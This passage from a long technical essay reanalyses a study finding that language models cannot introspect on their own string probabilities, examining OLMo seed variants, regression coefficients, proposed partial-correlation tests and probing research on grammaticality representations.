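where the 1 is the variance of G, the only part the two have in common. Now take a near-twin, B, that has the same G and F but its own peculiarities, e_B. The direct preferences of A and B correlate at 0.90, and A's answers correlate with B's probabilities at exactly the same 0.22. For a less similar model, whose peculiarities have a variance of 10, the similarity falls to 0.65 and the match with A's answers to 0.16. A's answers are informative, and they match similar models better, yet A has no advantage over its near-twin.

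Accuracy can still be high because it depends on the average preference, which does not affect a correlation. If G averages 3, the other parts average zero, and all of them are normally distributed, A's probabilities favour the grammatical sentence in about 83% of pairs and its answers favour it in about 98%.

A same-model effect would require A's answers to contain some of e_A. If e_A replaced the noise, A's answers would correlate at 0.45 with its own probabilities and still at only 0.22 with its near-twin's. Song and colleagues looked for this gap and did not find it.

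The part called F reflects real influences on probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) lists sentence length and word frequency among the influences unrelated to syntax. Changing even one word can introduce these influences, as when "he" replaces "Cordelia". Hu and colleagues found that in their English data, differences in probability tracked human ratings less closely when the two sentences in a pair differed more in meaning. The pattern was not clear in their Chinese data.

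Pasternak has experimental evidence that such influences disturb probabilities more than answers. He first tested models on emphasis marked in familiar ways, such as capitals or italics, then replaced the marks with random strings of symbols that any model would be unlikely to produce. Accuracy dropped more for string probabilities than for forced choices between two sentences. Forced choice significantly outperformed string probability in five comparisons with the familiar marks and in twelve with the random ones. How unlikely a model is to produce either sentence matters less when the question already contains both.

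It is still unclear where the grammatical part of the answers comes from. Song and colleagues infer that models use one body of knowledge to judge sentences and another to produce them. Pasternak considers two ways this could be true. The knowledge behind the answers might be factual, like knowing a recipe for bread, or it might be the knowledge a model uses to interpret text, which may differ from the knowledge it uses to write. On the second view, prompts test something like comprehension, and probabilities test something like production.

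In the toy calculation, the G in A's answers and the G in its probabilities could also come from the same grammatical representation inside the model. A's peculiarities would then enter only later, when the model computes the probability of each word. The answers would draw on the same grammatical knowledge as the probabilities, but not on the probabilities themselves. Experiment 1 would give the same results in this case as it would if the two kinds of knowledge were entirely separate.

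## Does the result hold for word prediction and for near-identical models?

The result holds for both word prediction and near-identical models. In their second experiment, Song and colleagues had models choose between two words that might end a sentence. Each model's answers again matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. They also analysed eight OLMo models separately, several of them nearly identical, and found no same-model effect in either experiment.

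### Why word prediction is simpler

To report which of two sentences it gives a higher probability, a model would need some internal equivalent of the sum of log probabilities that researchers calculate token by token. Choosing between two words is simpler because their probabilities come from a single distribution, or from a few in a row if a word takes up several tokens. An example is the choice between "marriage" and "fielder" after "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing".

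The word-prediction question also doesn't require the concept of grammar. Models are trained to predict the next word, so *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank) treats direct word predictions as the "ground truth" about a model's ability at the task. If models failed the first experiment only because they had never learned to connect the word "grammatical" with their own probabilities, they might still succeed when asked which word is more likely.

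One of the six prompts is very close to the direct measurement. The researchers ask the model which of the two words is most likely to come next "in the following sentence", give it the unfinished sentence, and measure the probabilities of the two words at that point. A model could continue the sentence without answering the question, and its peculiarities would probably carry over into the answer, so this prompt could produce a same-model effect without introspection. Averaging over the six prompts would have diluted such an effect, but the average shows no sign of one.

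### Four sets of items

Song and colleagues built four sets of 1,000 items. Each item has a beginning, the original final word, and an alternative word of equal or nearly equal frequency.

| Set | Beginning | Alternative | Original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing | fielder | marriage |
| News | Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their | untrained | base |
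| Nonsense | ani division good allay tolerant spite despite | crusader | stark |
| Random words | Onoclea click bachelorhood cannon fodder Gavialidae polished fatalism baryta | savours | inadmissible |

The Wikipedia sentences come from articles that the site lists as especially important. The models had very likely seen them in training, so they might have memorized how the sentences end. The news sentences reduce that risk because they were published between 26 and 30 October 2024. The training data of the Llama and OLMo models stops in December 2023. The makers of Qwen and Mistral don't disclose their training cutoffs, but they released the models in September and November 2024, so the training data is unlikely to include news from late October.

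Song and colleagues made the nonsense set by replacing every word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech. This roughly preserves the sentence structure, though the inflections are often wrong. The last set consists of words drawn at random from a list, so it has no sentence structure.

Nonsense is useful here because it has no correct ending. Suppose model A's answers and model B's probabilities each favour the right word in 99% of the Wikipedia items. The two must then agree on at least 98% of the items, so A's answers can agree with A's own probabilities at most two percentage points more often than with B's. If no word is right and nothing else leads the two models to favour the same word, they will agree about half the time, and A's answers could match A's own probabilities much more often than that.

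The synthetic items still contain cues that any model trained on English could pick up on. In the nonsense set, the original word has a part of speech that fits the sentence, and the alternative often does not. In the random set, Song and colleagues matched the two words for frequency by lemma, which counts "savour", "savours" and "savoured" together, but the exact forms differ in frequency, with the alternatives more common on average. The synthetic sets therefore reduce the influence of shared knowledge without removing it.

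### Choices and correlations

On the Wikipedia and news sentences, the models chose the original word almost every time, whether the researchers compared probabilities or asked the models directly. As with grammar, the smaller models did somewhat better when judged by probability. On the two synthetic sets, the models' stated choices were split about evenly between the original word and the alternative. Their probabilities leaned towards the original word in the nonsense set and slightly towards the alternative in the random set, as expected from the two cues.

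Because neither word in the synthetic items is correct, a model with firm and consistent preferences could still pick the original half the time. The even split therefore doesn't show that the models responded randomly, as Song and colleagues describe. The correlations are more informative, and they are not zero. The table gives the coefficients from the regression used in the grammar experiment, run separately on each set. As before, introspection should make the class coefficients negative, an asterisk marks significance at the 1% level, and the last row is β₀ + β₁.

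| | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (β₁) | 0.40* | 0.83* | 0.49* | 0.56* |
| Seed variant | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Base/instruct | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Same family | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.065* | 0.065* |
| Other | 0.048* | 0.070* | 0.079* | 0.089* |
| Average for self pairs | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

All sixteen class coefficients are positive, but those for seed variants and base/instruct pairs are too small to distinguish from zero. The two "same family" coefficients without an asterisk are significant at the 5% level. The positive values for distant models may have the same causes as in the grammar experiment, so they are weak evidence that models predict others better than themselves.

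Similarity matters much more for word prediction than it did for grammar. Its coefficient is four to eight times the 0.10 found on the disputed sentence pairs. By this formula, A's answers predict an unrelated model's probabilities as well as they predict A's own only when the two models' direct preferences correlate at about 0.84 to 0.92, depending on the set, compared with about 0.5 for the disputed grammar pairs.

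The match between a model's answers and its probabilities is less than half as strong on nonsense as on news (last row). A model that could introspect on its probabilities should be able to report which of two absurd endings it gives the higher probability, since it assigns probabilities to nonsense as readily as to news. Much of the match on real text probably comes from judgments of how obvious an ending is, which all the models share. Preferences between absurd endings may also be weaker and noisier, which would lower the correlation even if a model had some access to its own probabilities.

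On all four sets, larger models gave answers that better matched the probabilities of models in general. The effect was largest for random words, where each doubling of the answering model's size raised the predicted correlation by about 0.03. This set had no correct answers, so the larger models can't have benefited from knowing more of them. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the prompts better, which would explain why the improvement extends to other models' probabilities.

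They also repeated the regression on the models with at least 70 billion parameters and describe the result as robust. That is true of the absence of a same-model effect, since no class coefficient was significantly negative on any set. But the effect of similarity remained significant only for Wikipedia.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. On tasks that included predicting which word a model would write at a given position in its reply, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But the other models were different systems, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the comparison did not adjust for how similar they were to the model being predicted.

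### How the OLMo variants differ

Song and colleagues describe their seed variants in the main text as different random initialisations of the same model, but in an appendix as models trained on the same data in a different order. This matters because initialisation fills a model's parameters with random numbers before training begins. Models with different initialisations are therefore distinct from the start, but models that differ only in data order may have been identical for most of their training.

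The developers' records support the appendix. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2 in two stages. The first was long and used mostly web pages, while the second, called mid-training, was short and used better web text, reference works and mathematics. They ran the first stage once for each model size and repeated only the second. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the first stage used 5 trillion tokens. Three mid-training runs used 100 billion tokens each and a fourth used 300 billion, and the final model averages the weights from all four.

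The Allen Institute's *OLMo* code repository lists the random seed for each of these runs and provides training settings that start every run from the first stage's last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Neelectric asked the developers in *Stage clarifications* whether the three 7-billion-parameter runs branched off from a single checkpoint, and a reply confirmed that they did.

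Song and colleagues' three 13-billion-parameter variants are presumably the 100-billion-token runs, because the fourth run used more data. Any two of these runs shared an initialisation, were the same model for the first 98% of their training, and then saw the same text in a different order.

Those last few percent of training did change the models considerably. Mid-training raised the smaller model's average score on a group of standard tests from 53.0 to 62.9. But every variant went through much the same change, and averaging the runs seems to alter their abilities only a little. When Walsh and colleagues tried six mixtures of mid-training data, the model made by averaging three runs scored 0.3 to 2.0 points higher than the best single run on a set of multiple-choice tests.

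*PolyPythias* (2025) provides models that fit the description in the main text. It added 45 complete pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Song and colleagues did not use these models, so their test doesn't show whether a model's answers would distinguish it from a model of the same size trained from scratch with a different seed.

### The closest comparison

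In the main regressions, the coefficient for seed variants compares OLMo models with a baseline that also contains Llama, Qwen and Mistral models paired with themselves. A difference between OLMo and those families could hide a same-model effect or be mistaken for one. The separate OLMo analysis avoids this problem by using the same eight models on both sides of the comparison. Its baseline is pairs of different OLMo models, so self-access would make the self coefficient positive.

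| | Two different OLMo models | Same model | Self coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all 1,048 pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | 0.161 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 | +0.008 |

The models matched themselves slightly worse than they matched one another on the disputed grammar pairs, where Song and colleagues thought introspection was most likely to appear. That coefficient is negative, and the other five are positive but tiny. None of the six is significant. For each, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

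Even the small positive values can be explained without self-access. With four models at each size, one model's answers can be paired with a different model's probabilities in 56 ways. Only 24 of these pairs use models of the same size, and the other 32 combine a 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one. Models of different sizes are less alike than near-copies, which should lower the baseline and give self pairs a slight advantage. This regression doesn't control for similarity, so it doesn't remove that advantage, but self pairs still did not stand out.

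## How much does the null result prove?

Song and colleagues' findings are good evidence that a model's answers don't mainly come from reading its own probabilities. They are much weaker evidence that models have no access to those probabilities, because comparing a model with its near-copies was very unlikely to detect weak access.

Song and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in the abstract posted online than in the discussion. In the abstract they write "we show that LLMs cannot introspect", while in the discussion they write that they found no evidence of introspection. They also acknowledge that their result is null and that another setting, such as one with larger commercial models, might still produce a positive result.

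Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They point out that a model uses its internal states to classify the sentiment of a review, yet nobody concludes that it introspects on them. If they are right, a same-model effect would not have established introspection, but proof that models lack privileged access would rule it out. A null result can provide that proof only if the test would have detected privileged access had there been any.

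### What an imperfect reading would look like

Song and colleagues do not work out how noisy self-access would affect their measurements. The coefficients used here come from their paper, but the derivation and calculations do not.

Suppose model A does consult its own probabilities, but imperfectly. Its stated preference is then its direct preference, multiplied by some positive constant *c*, plus noise that has nothing to do with any model's probabilities:

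ΔMeta_A = c · ΔDirect_A + u_A

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Since the noise is unrelated to B's probabilities, it adds nothing to the covariance between A's answers and those probabilities:

Cov(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = c · Cov(ΔDirect_A, ΔDirect_B)

Dividing by the standard deviations gives

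r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_A) × r(ΔDirect_A, ΔDirect_B)

So the match between A's answers and B's probabilities equals the match between A's answers and A's own probabilities, multiplied by the similarity of the two models. When B is A, the similarity is 1 and the formula still holds, so the self pair lies on the same straight line as all the other pairs.

On the disputed grammar pairs, model A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at about 0.14. If those probabilities correlate at 0.98 (an assumed figure) with those of a seed variant, the same model trained from a different random seed, then A's answers should correlate with the variant's probabilities at 0.14 × 0.98 ≈ 0.137, a gap of only 0.003. Even if A's answers correlated perfectly with its own probabilities, the gap would be only 0.02.

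A model could therefore consult its own probabilities without producing the jump that would count as introspection in this test. In the invented example earlier, A's answers correlated at 0.40 with its own probabilities and at 0.24 with those of a near-twin whose similarity was 0.95. If A had simply read its own probabilities with some noise, the correlation with the near-twin would have been 0.38. To bring it down to 0.24, A's answers would have to give extra weight to whatever sets A apart from the near-twin and less weight to what the two have in common.

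The regression has the same problem. It includes similarity as a predictor, and a noisy reading raises the correlations exactly in line with similarity. The similarity coefficient would therefore absorb the whole effect and leave the kinship coefficients at zero. They would also be zero if models had no self-access and merely resembled one another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the lack of a same-model effect as compatible with a kind of privileged access.

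### Unrelated models match too well

If model A judges sentences purely by reading its own probabilities, its answers carry information about another model only through those probabilities. The correlation between A's answers and the other model's probabilities should then fall in proportion to the similarity between the two models. If the similarity is 0.6, that correlation should be 60% of the correlation between A's answers and A's own probabilities. Comparing A with dissimilar models would test this prediction.

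In the main grammar regression, the fitted self correlation is 0.032 + 0.103 = 0.135. For an unrelated model at an illustrative similarity of 0.6, the fitted value is 0.032 + 0.103 × 0.6 + 0.050 ≈ 0.144. Under pure self-reading, the unrelated model's value would be 0.135 × 0.6 = 0.081.

| Model supplying the probabilities | Similarity to A | Pure self-reading | Fitted by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
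| A itself | 1.00 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Seed variant | 0.98 | 0.132 | 0.137 |
| Unrelated model | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.144 |
| Unrelated model | 0.22 | 0.030 | 0.105 |

The last row may be closer to the real models. Unrelated pairs scored 0.03 below self pairs on average. With a slope of 0.103 and a class adjustment of +0.050, this gap implies an average similarity of about 0.22, assuming that both regressions used the same correlations. Because the 0.03 is rounded, the true average could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.27. Throughout that range, unrelated models match A's answers at least three times as well as self-reading allows.

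Across all 1,048 grammar pairs, the contrast is weaker but in the same direction. At a similarity of 0.6, the fitted value is 0.35, compared with 0.23 under self-reading.

If A's answers were only a blurred copy of its own probabilities, they could not predict a dissimilar model's probabilities this well. They must contain something that the models share and that A's probabilities reflect only partly, which could be knowledge of grammar. In the earlier toy calculation, A's answers depended only on the strength of the grammatical contrast. They correlated at 0.22 with the probabilities of a near-twin whose similarity to A was 0.90, and at 0.16 with those of a model whose similarity was 0.65. Both correlations are about a quarter of the similarity, so a line through them reaches 0.25 at a similarity of 1. A's answers correlated with its own probabilities at only 0.22, which is below the line,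 because the peculiarities of A's probabilities add noise when its answers don't depend on them.

Shared knowledge and self-reading can thus both produce a match between one model's answers and another's probabilities that declines in a straight line as the models become less similar. A model's match with its own probabilities would lie on that line if its answers are noisy readings of those probabilities, and below it if they rest on knowledge the models share. In the grammar experiment, the positive coefficients for "same family" and "other" mean that models' matches with themselves fell below the line.

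Differences between the models make this inference less secure. For a single answering model, the formula holds whatever the other model is like. But the published regression pools 21 answering models with different self correlations. If the models with the most informative answers happened to dominate the unrelated pairs at some level of similarity, the fitted value there would exceed what the average self correlation predicts. This could explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. To produce 0.144 at a similarity of 0.6, the answering models would need self correlations averaging 0.24, and no correlation on the disputed pairs exceeded 0.25. A straight line fitted to such a mixed group may also be inaccurate at any particular similarity.

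The word-prediction experiment is harder to interpret. On the Wikipedia sentences, the fitted value for an unrelated model at a similarity of 0.6 is 0.24, close to the 0.21 that self-reading predicts. On the other three sets, the fitted line for unrelated models is so steep that it crosses the self-reading prediction, at a similarity of 0.84 for news and about 0.77 for the two synthetic sets. Unrelated models match better than self-reading predicts above those points and worse below them. The coefficients alone don't show whether most of the models are above or below the crossing points.

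Even for grammar, the evidence counts only against the claim that a model's answers come entirely from reading its own probabilities. A model could combine general knowledge of English with weak access to its own probabilities. Its answers would then match unrelated models' probabilities well, and the access would slightly improve their match with its own, perhaps by less than the 0.003 calculated above.

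### A cleaner test

A partial correlation could isolate that small addition. It measures how strongly two quantities are related once everything that a third quantity predicts about them has been removed from both. Here, one would correlate A's answers with A's probabilities while controlling for the probabilities of a near-twin, B. Write *r*_AA for the correlation of A's answers with A's probabilities, *r*_AB for their correlation with B's, and *s* for the similarity of the two models. The partial correlation is

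(r_AA − r_AB · s) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − s²)]

With the earlier figures of 0.14, 0.137 and 0.98, this correlation is about 0.028, ten times the raw gap. The reverse calculation correlates A's answers with B's probabilities while controlling for A's. Under pure self-reading, the result is exactly zero, because B's probabilities add no information about A's answers beyond what A's own probabilities provide.

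A positive value in the first calculation would not be enough to show self-access. If A's answers reflect only a knowledge of grammar that both models share, two sets of probabilities still estimate that knowledge better than one. A's probabilities then help to predict A's answers after controlling for B's, and B's help just as much after controlling for A's. In the toy calculation, both partial correlations are about 0.05. With self-access, the partial correlation would be larger for A's probabilities than for B's.

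That difference could also arise if A's probabilities happened to be a better guide to grammar than B's. Researchers could check for this by running the comparison in both directions. If the models introspect, each model's own probabilities should predict its answers better than the other model's do. Researchers could also control for the average probabilities of many near-twins instead of those of a single one. Averaging cancels the twins' individual peculiarities and leaves what they share, so almost all that A's probabilities can add is what is peculiar to A. The ten seeds per model size in *PolyPythias* would suit this design, if models that small can answer the questions.

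The expected partial correlation of 0.028 is hard to detect with 294 sentence pairs, because chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.06 in either direction. For a single pair of models, an experimenter would need roughly 10,000 sentence pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.028 from zero at the usual 5% level, and more to show that one partial correlation exceeds the other. An experiment of that size is feasible, since Hu and colleagues tested their account of grammar and probability on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

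Another way to separate a model from its near-twin is to look only at items on which they differ. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, did this with models trained to answer questions about their own internal quantities, such as the probability they had assigned to the next token. The training itself changed many of those quantities, so the correct answer for the finished model was often wrong for its near-twin, the earlier version. On those items, the finished model mostly gave its own current value. Similarity between the two versions cannot explain correct answers on items where they differ.

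But Geiping had trained the models on the correct answers, and recalculated those answers throughout training so that they described the current model. The result suggests that models can learn to report such quantities, but it does not show that the models in Song and colleagues' study, which had no such training, could already do so.

### What the data can and cannot exclude

The study does limit how strong any self-access could be. If the answers came only from self-reading, the self correlation of 0.14 on the disputed pairs would mean that a model's direct preferences explain about 2% of the variation in its answers. On all the pairs, where the self correlation is 0.38, they would explain about 15%.

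The answer format probably doesn't explain why these figures are so low. Even if a model reported only which sentence was more probable, always with the same confidence, its reports would correlate with its direct preferences at about 0.80, assuming those preferences were normally distributed around zero. Any access the models had to their own probabilities was poor, or they made little use of it when answering.

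The study is less able to rule out weak access. Only 21 of the 441 combinations pair a model's answers with its own probabilities, and adding another model would add only one more such pair. The combinations also aren't independent. Each model's answers appear in 21 of them, so one model that handles the questions badly lowers 21 correlations. An ordinary regression treats the combinations as independent and will usually understate the uncertainty. This makes the absence of a same-model effect less conclusive, and weakens the evidence from the positive coefficients that count against self-reading. A regression with a separate baseline for each model's answers and for each model's probabilities would remove much of this problem, and would also remove the effect of differences in model size.

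The separate OLMo analysis gives a rough idea of how precise the estimates are. On the disputed pairs, the self coefficient was −0.011, and chance would produce a value at least that far from zero more than a quarter of the time. The standard error must therefore be at least 0.009, so a 95% confidence interval reaches at least +0.007 and includes the advantage of 0.003 expected from a noisy reading.

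On all 1,048 pairs, the OLMo result is harder to reconcile with pure self-reading. The models matched themselves at 0.363 and one another at 0.362. Self-reading would produce so small a difference only if the direct preferences of different OLMo models correlated at 0.998 on average. That is hard to believe because more than half of the model pairings combine different sizes, although the difference between the two scores has a margin of error.

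Averaging over the prompts reduces the power further. Three of the eight grammar prompts were questions about what the model would produce. If only those three led a model to use its probabilities, an advantage of 0.003 on them would be only about 0.001 when averaged over all eight.

### Questions and models outside the test

The other five grammar prompts were about English, not the model, so a model could answer them well without reporting its string probabilities. It might instead use an internal signal of grammaticality, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* suggests is separate from string probability. The model would then be reporting on an internal state, but Song and colleagues' measure might not detect this. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the word-prediction prompts that ask which word is more likely to come next, and those prompts also showed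 no same-model effect on average.

The models also had to answer at once, whereas many newer models write out a chain of reasoning first. A model allowed to do this could try out each sentence in a context where it might occur, or consider how it would normally phrase the thought. This might make its answers better predictors of its own probabilities, though whether it should count as introspection is debatable.

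All 21 models were open ones from 2024, and outsiders cannot run the test on most commercial models. The companies behind those models could.

A different kind of experiment shows how badly a test in one set-up can underestimate a model. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's internal activity while it read one of nine numbered sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. When they made the change in the first layer of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, it named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. When they made a change of the same relative strength six layers later, it was right only 37.7% of the time.

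Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the model also did no better than chance at locating the altered sentence, although a simple classifier trained on its internal activity located it 98.3% of the time. The information was in the model well before its answers reflected it. This is a reason not to extend Song and colleagues' result to models and prompts they did not try. It does not suggest that their models had hidden self-access, because an artificial disturbance is not a preference between two sentences.

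### Replications and related tests

No direct replication of the comparison has turned up, on the original models or newer ones, nor has a published critique of its statistics. Pasternak comes closest to a critique when he remarks that the conclusion rests on null results. His experiments include newer models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, but they compare the accuracy of prompts and probabilities and do not test for self-access.

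Two related studies from 2026 tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, and also found no privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and, separately, on the same kind of claims about each other. After training, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Near-copies are less of a problem in this comparison, because the two models come from different companies and have more room to differ. But each model learned from explicit evidence about the model it had to predict, which could make up for a lack of access.

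The other study, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave on further questions. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when given the same records. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at drawing conclusions from a record, which could hide a small advantage that the models have in predicting themselves. Neither study compared answers with string probabilities. For judgments about sentences, the quickest next step may be to reanalyse the original experiment. Song and colleagues have published their code and data, so the check on proportionality could be run separately for each of the 21 answering models.

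## What inside the model could its judgments draw on?

When a model judges two sentences, it could draw on at least two kinds of information that researchers have found inside language models. One reflects how unexpected each word was, which is close to string probability. The other separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and is only weakly related to probability. Experiments have not yet shown that models use either kind to judge sentences.

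### Reading a sentence inside a question

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises that list in a series of layers. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the output head turns the hidden state into a probability for every token that might come next.

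Suppose a prompt contains the question "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", then the two sentences about the keys, and finally the words "My answer is". At the word "cabinet" in the first sentence, the model computes probabilities for "are", "is" and every other token, just as it would if it were writing the sentence. The program that runs the model doesn't use these probabilities, because the prompt already contains the next word. The same is true at every position before the end of the prompt, where the program uses the probabilities of "1" and "2".

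The program never passes the ignored probabilities back to the model. Even when a model generates text, only the chosen token returns as input. A model that gave "are" a probability of 0.30 therefore never receives that number. But later positions can draw on the hidden states that produced it through attention.

The model's judgments can draw on only part of its earlier computation, because a layer can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. When the model processes "are", layer 21 can use what layers 1 to 20 produced at "cabinet". No layer can read what layer 32, the last layer, produced there for the output head. Later positions therefore have access only to partly formed predictions.

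A model's predictions can be informative before the final layer. Researchers examine these earlier predictions with the logit lens, which applies the output head directly to each layer's hidden states (*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, 2026). *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used this method on three models and compared their predictions with the words people choose to complete a sentence. Even in the first layer, the most popular completions typically had the highest probabilities and the least popular the lowest. Over the later layers, the probabilities changed quite differently in the three models.

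An experiment also provides evidence that models return to earlier hidden states when they answer a question about a text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B respond to a request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its response. Programs that run transformers store what attention needs from earlier tokens, and the researchers replaced the stored data for this request with data from a request to describe haggis. In each of the eight subject areas they tried, there was some point at which the replacement made the model wrongly report that someone else had begun its response. The replacement could have this effect even when they made it just before the verdict.

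### What reporting a string probability would take

To report which of two sentences has the higher string probability, a model would have to register how improbable each token was, add this up for each sentence and turn the difference into a preference for "1" or "2".

Llama 3.1 70B has some of what it would need to introspect on its own probabilities. It carries a signal of how surprising the latest token was, and that signal influences its next predictions. G. and Lindsey sorted the model's hidden states by the probability it had assigned to the latest token. By layer 21 of 80, the average hidden states formed an orderly curve from expected tokens to surprising ones. When they pushed hidden states towards the surprising end, the model's next predictions became less certain.

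A minimal pair also makes the addition much easier. In the invented keys example, the difference between "are" and "is" contributed 1.61 of the 1.83 in ΔDirect. A model that compared the log probabilities it gave those two words would recover most of ΔDirect without adding anything up.

But a sentence's surprise inside a question differs from the surprise used to compute ΔDirect, which Song and colleagues measured on each sentence by itself. In the question, the second sentence nearly repeats the first. After "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk", a model may well give "are" a higher probability at the same point in the next sentence, which would make "is" more surprising. If the sentence with "is" comes first, the same effect would make "are" more surprising. Averaging over the two orders removes this effect only if it is equally large in both.

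The chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive also changes their probabilities. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and rises as the probabilities spread over more tokens. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web pages without the chat format. Further comparisons showed that the format and the model's authorship of the text each lowered the entropy. In the base version, the format had little effect and authorship had none.

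So even a model that perfectly reported its surprise at the words in the prompt would not match ΔDirect exactly. To do better, it would have to work out how probable the words would have been without the question, which is harder than reading a stored signal. This could be another reason the correlations in Song and colleagues' study were low.

### Finding probability and grammaticality in hidden states

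A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict a property of a text from a language model's hidden states. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, a group at MIT built one probe for log probability and another for grammaticality, and applied them to six base models. The group gave the models each sentence alone, with no question about it.

To train the grammaticality probe, the researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe learned to separate originals from damaged copies using only the hidden state at the last token, usually a full stop. They then tested it on benchmarks such as BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler. They trained the log probability probe on the undamaged sentences to predict the average log probability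 per token.

| Model | Log probability recovered (R²) | BLiMP accuracy, string probability | BLiMP accuracy, probe | Correlation of probe score with log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.59 | 79% | 84% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 78% | 84–85% | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 75% | 86–87% | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 75% | 88% | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.58 | 77–78% | 85% | 0.23 |
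| OLMo 3 7B | 0.51 | 79–80% | 80–81% | 0.30 |

R² is the share of the variation between sentences that a probe accounts for, so probes on the hidden state at the full stop account for one half to two thirds of the variation in average log probability. That may be too imprecise for a good report on minimal pairs, because most of the variation is between unrelated sentences and the differences within pairs are much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the log probability per token had a variance of 1.29 across the test sentences. With an R² of 0.65, the probe's typical error is the square root of 0.35 × 1.29, or about 0.67. The two sentences about the keys differ by only about 0.2 per token.

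The errors for two sentences that differ in one word are probably similar and so may largely cancel out in a comparison, but the published figures don't show how much. They show that a model could tell a probable sentence from an improbable one at the full stop, but not that it could tell which of two near-identical sentences is more probable.

The grammaticality probes did better than string probability on BLiMP in all six models, by about 1 to 13 percentage points. The results varied by construction. For subject–verb agreement, as in the sentences about the keys, the probes scored 88–97% and string probability 79–88%. For ellipsis, where part of a sentence is left out, string probability did better in every model. The probes also did worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". One would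 expect this of probes that respond more to grammar than to likelihood.

The Spearman correlations in the last column of the table, which compare rankings instead of exact values, also suggest that the two measures differ. Probe scores rise with log probability, but only loosely. Adding log probability as an input to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve it.

The group also showed the six models a few worked examples and then asked them whether sentences were grammatical. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for every model and every English benchmark. The two smallest models answered BLiMP questions almost at random, although probes on their hidden states could pick the better sentence of a BLiMP pair at least 84% of the time. Since these were base models and each question showed only one sentence, the results probably understate how well an instruction-tuned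 model could choose between two sentences. They do show that a model can contain a usable grammaticality signal and still give poor answers.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and subtracted one average from the other:

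θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The result, θ, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · *x* is above zero, where *x* is the sentence's hidden state minus the overall average. Because the probe has so little to adjust, it has little room to learn a complicated rule that the model never computed.

Li and Kim derived the direction from example sentences in the linguistics literature and tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. It worked on 13% of the sets in the weakest model and 94% in the strongest, Qwen3 14B. They also found that the signal was absent just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical and present at that word, so the models seem to register an error as soon as they reach it.

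Li and Kim's most useful experiment for the question of introspection separates grammar from probability. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so a probe meant to detect grammar might learn to detect probability instead. They therefore derived the probe's direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability would then get most new sentences wrong, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model.

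When Li and Kim used the probe to choose between the sentences of a pair, it was up to 13.4 points less accurate than string probability in small models and up to 6.89 points more accurate in large ones. Song and colleagues found a similar reversal with model size when they compared prompting with probability. The similarity would make sense if large models use the grammaticality signal to answer prompts, but larger models are better at many things, so the two trends may have separate causes.

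### Why a successful probe is not enough

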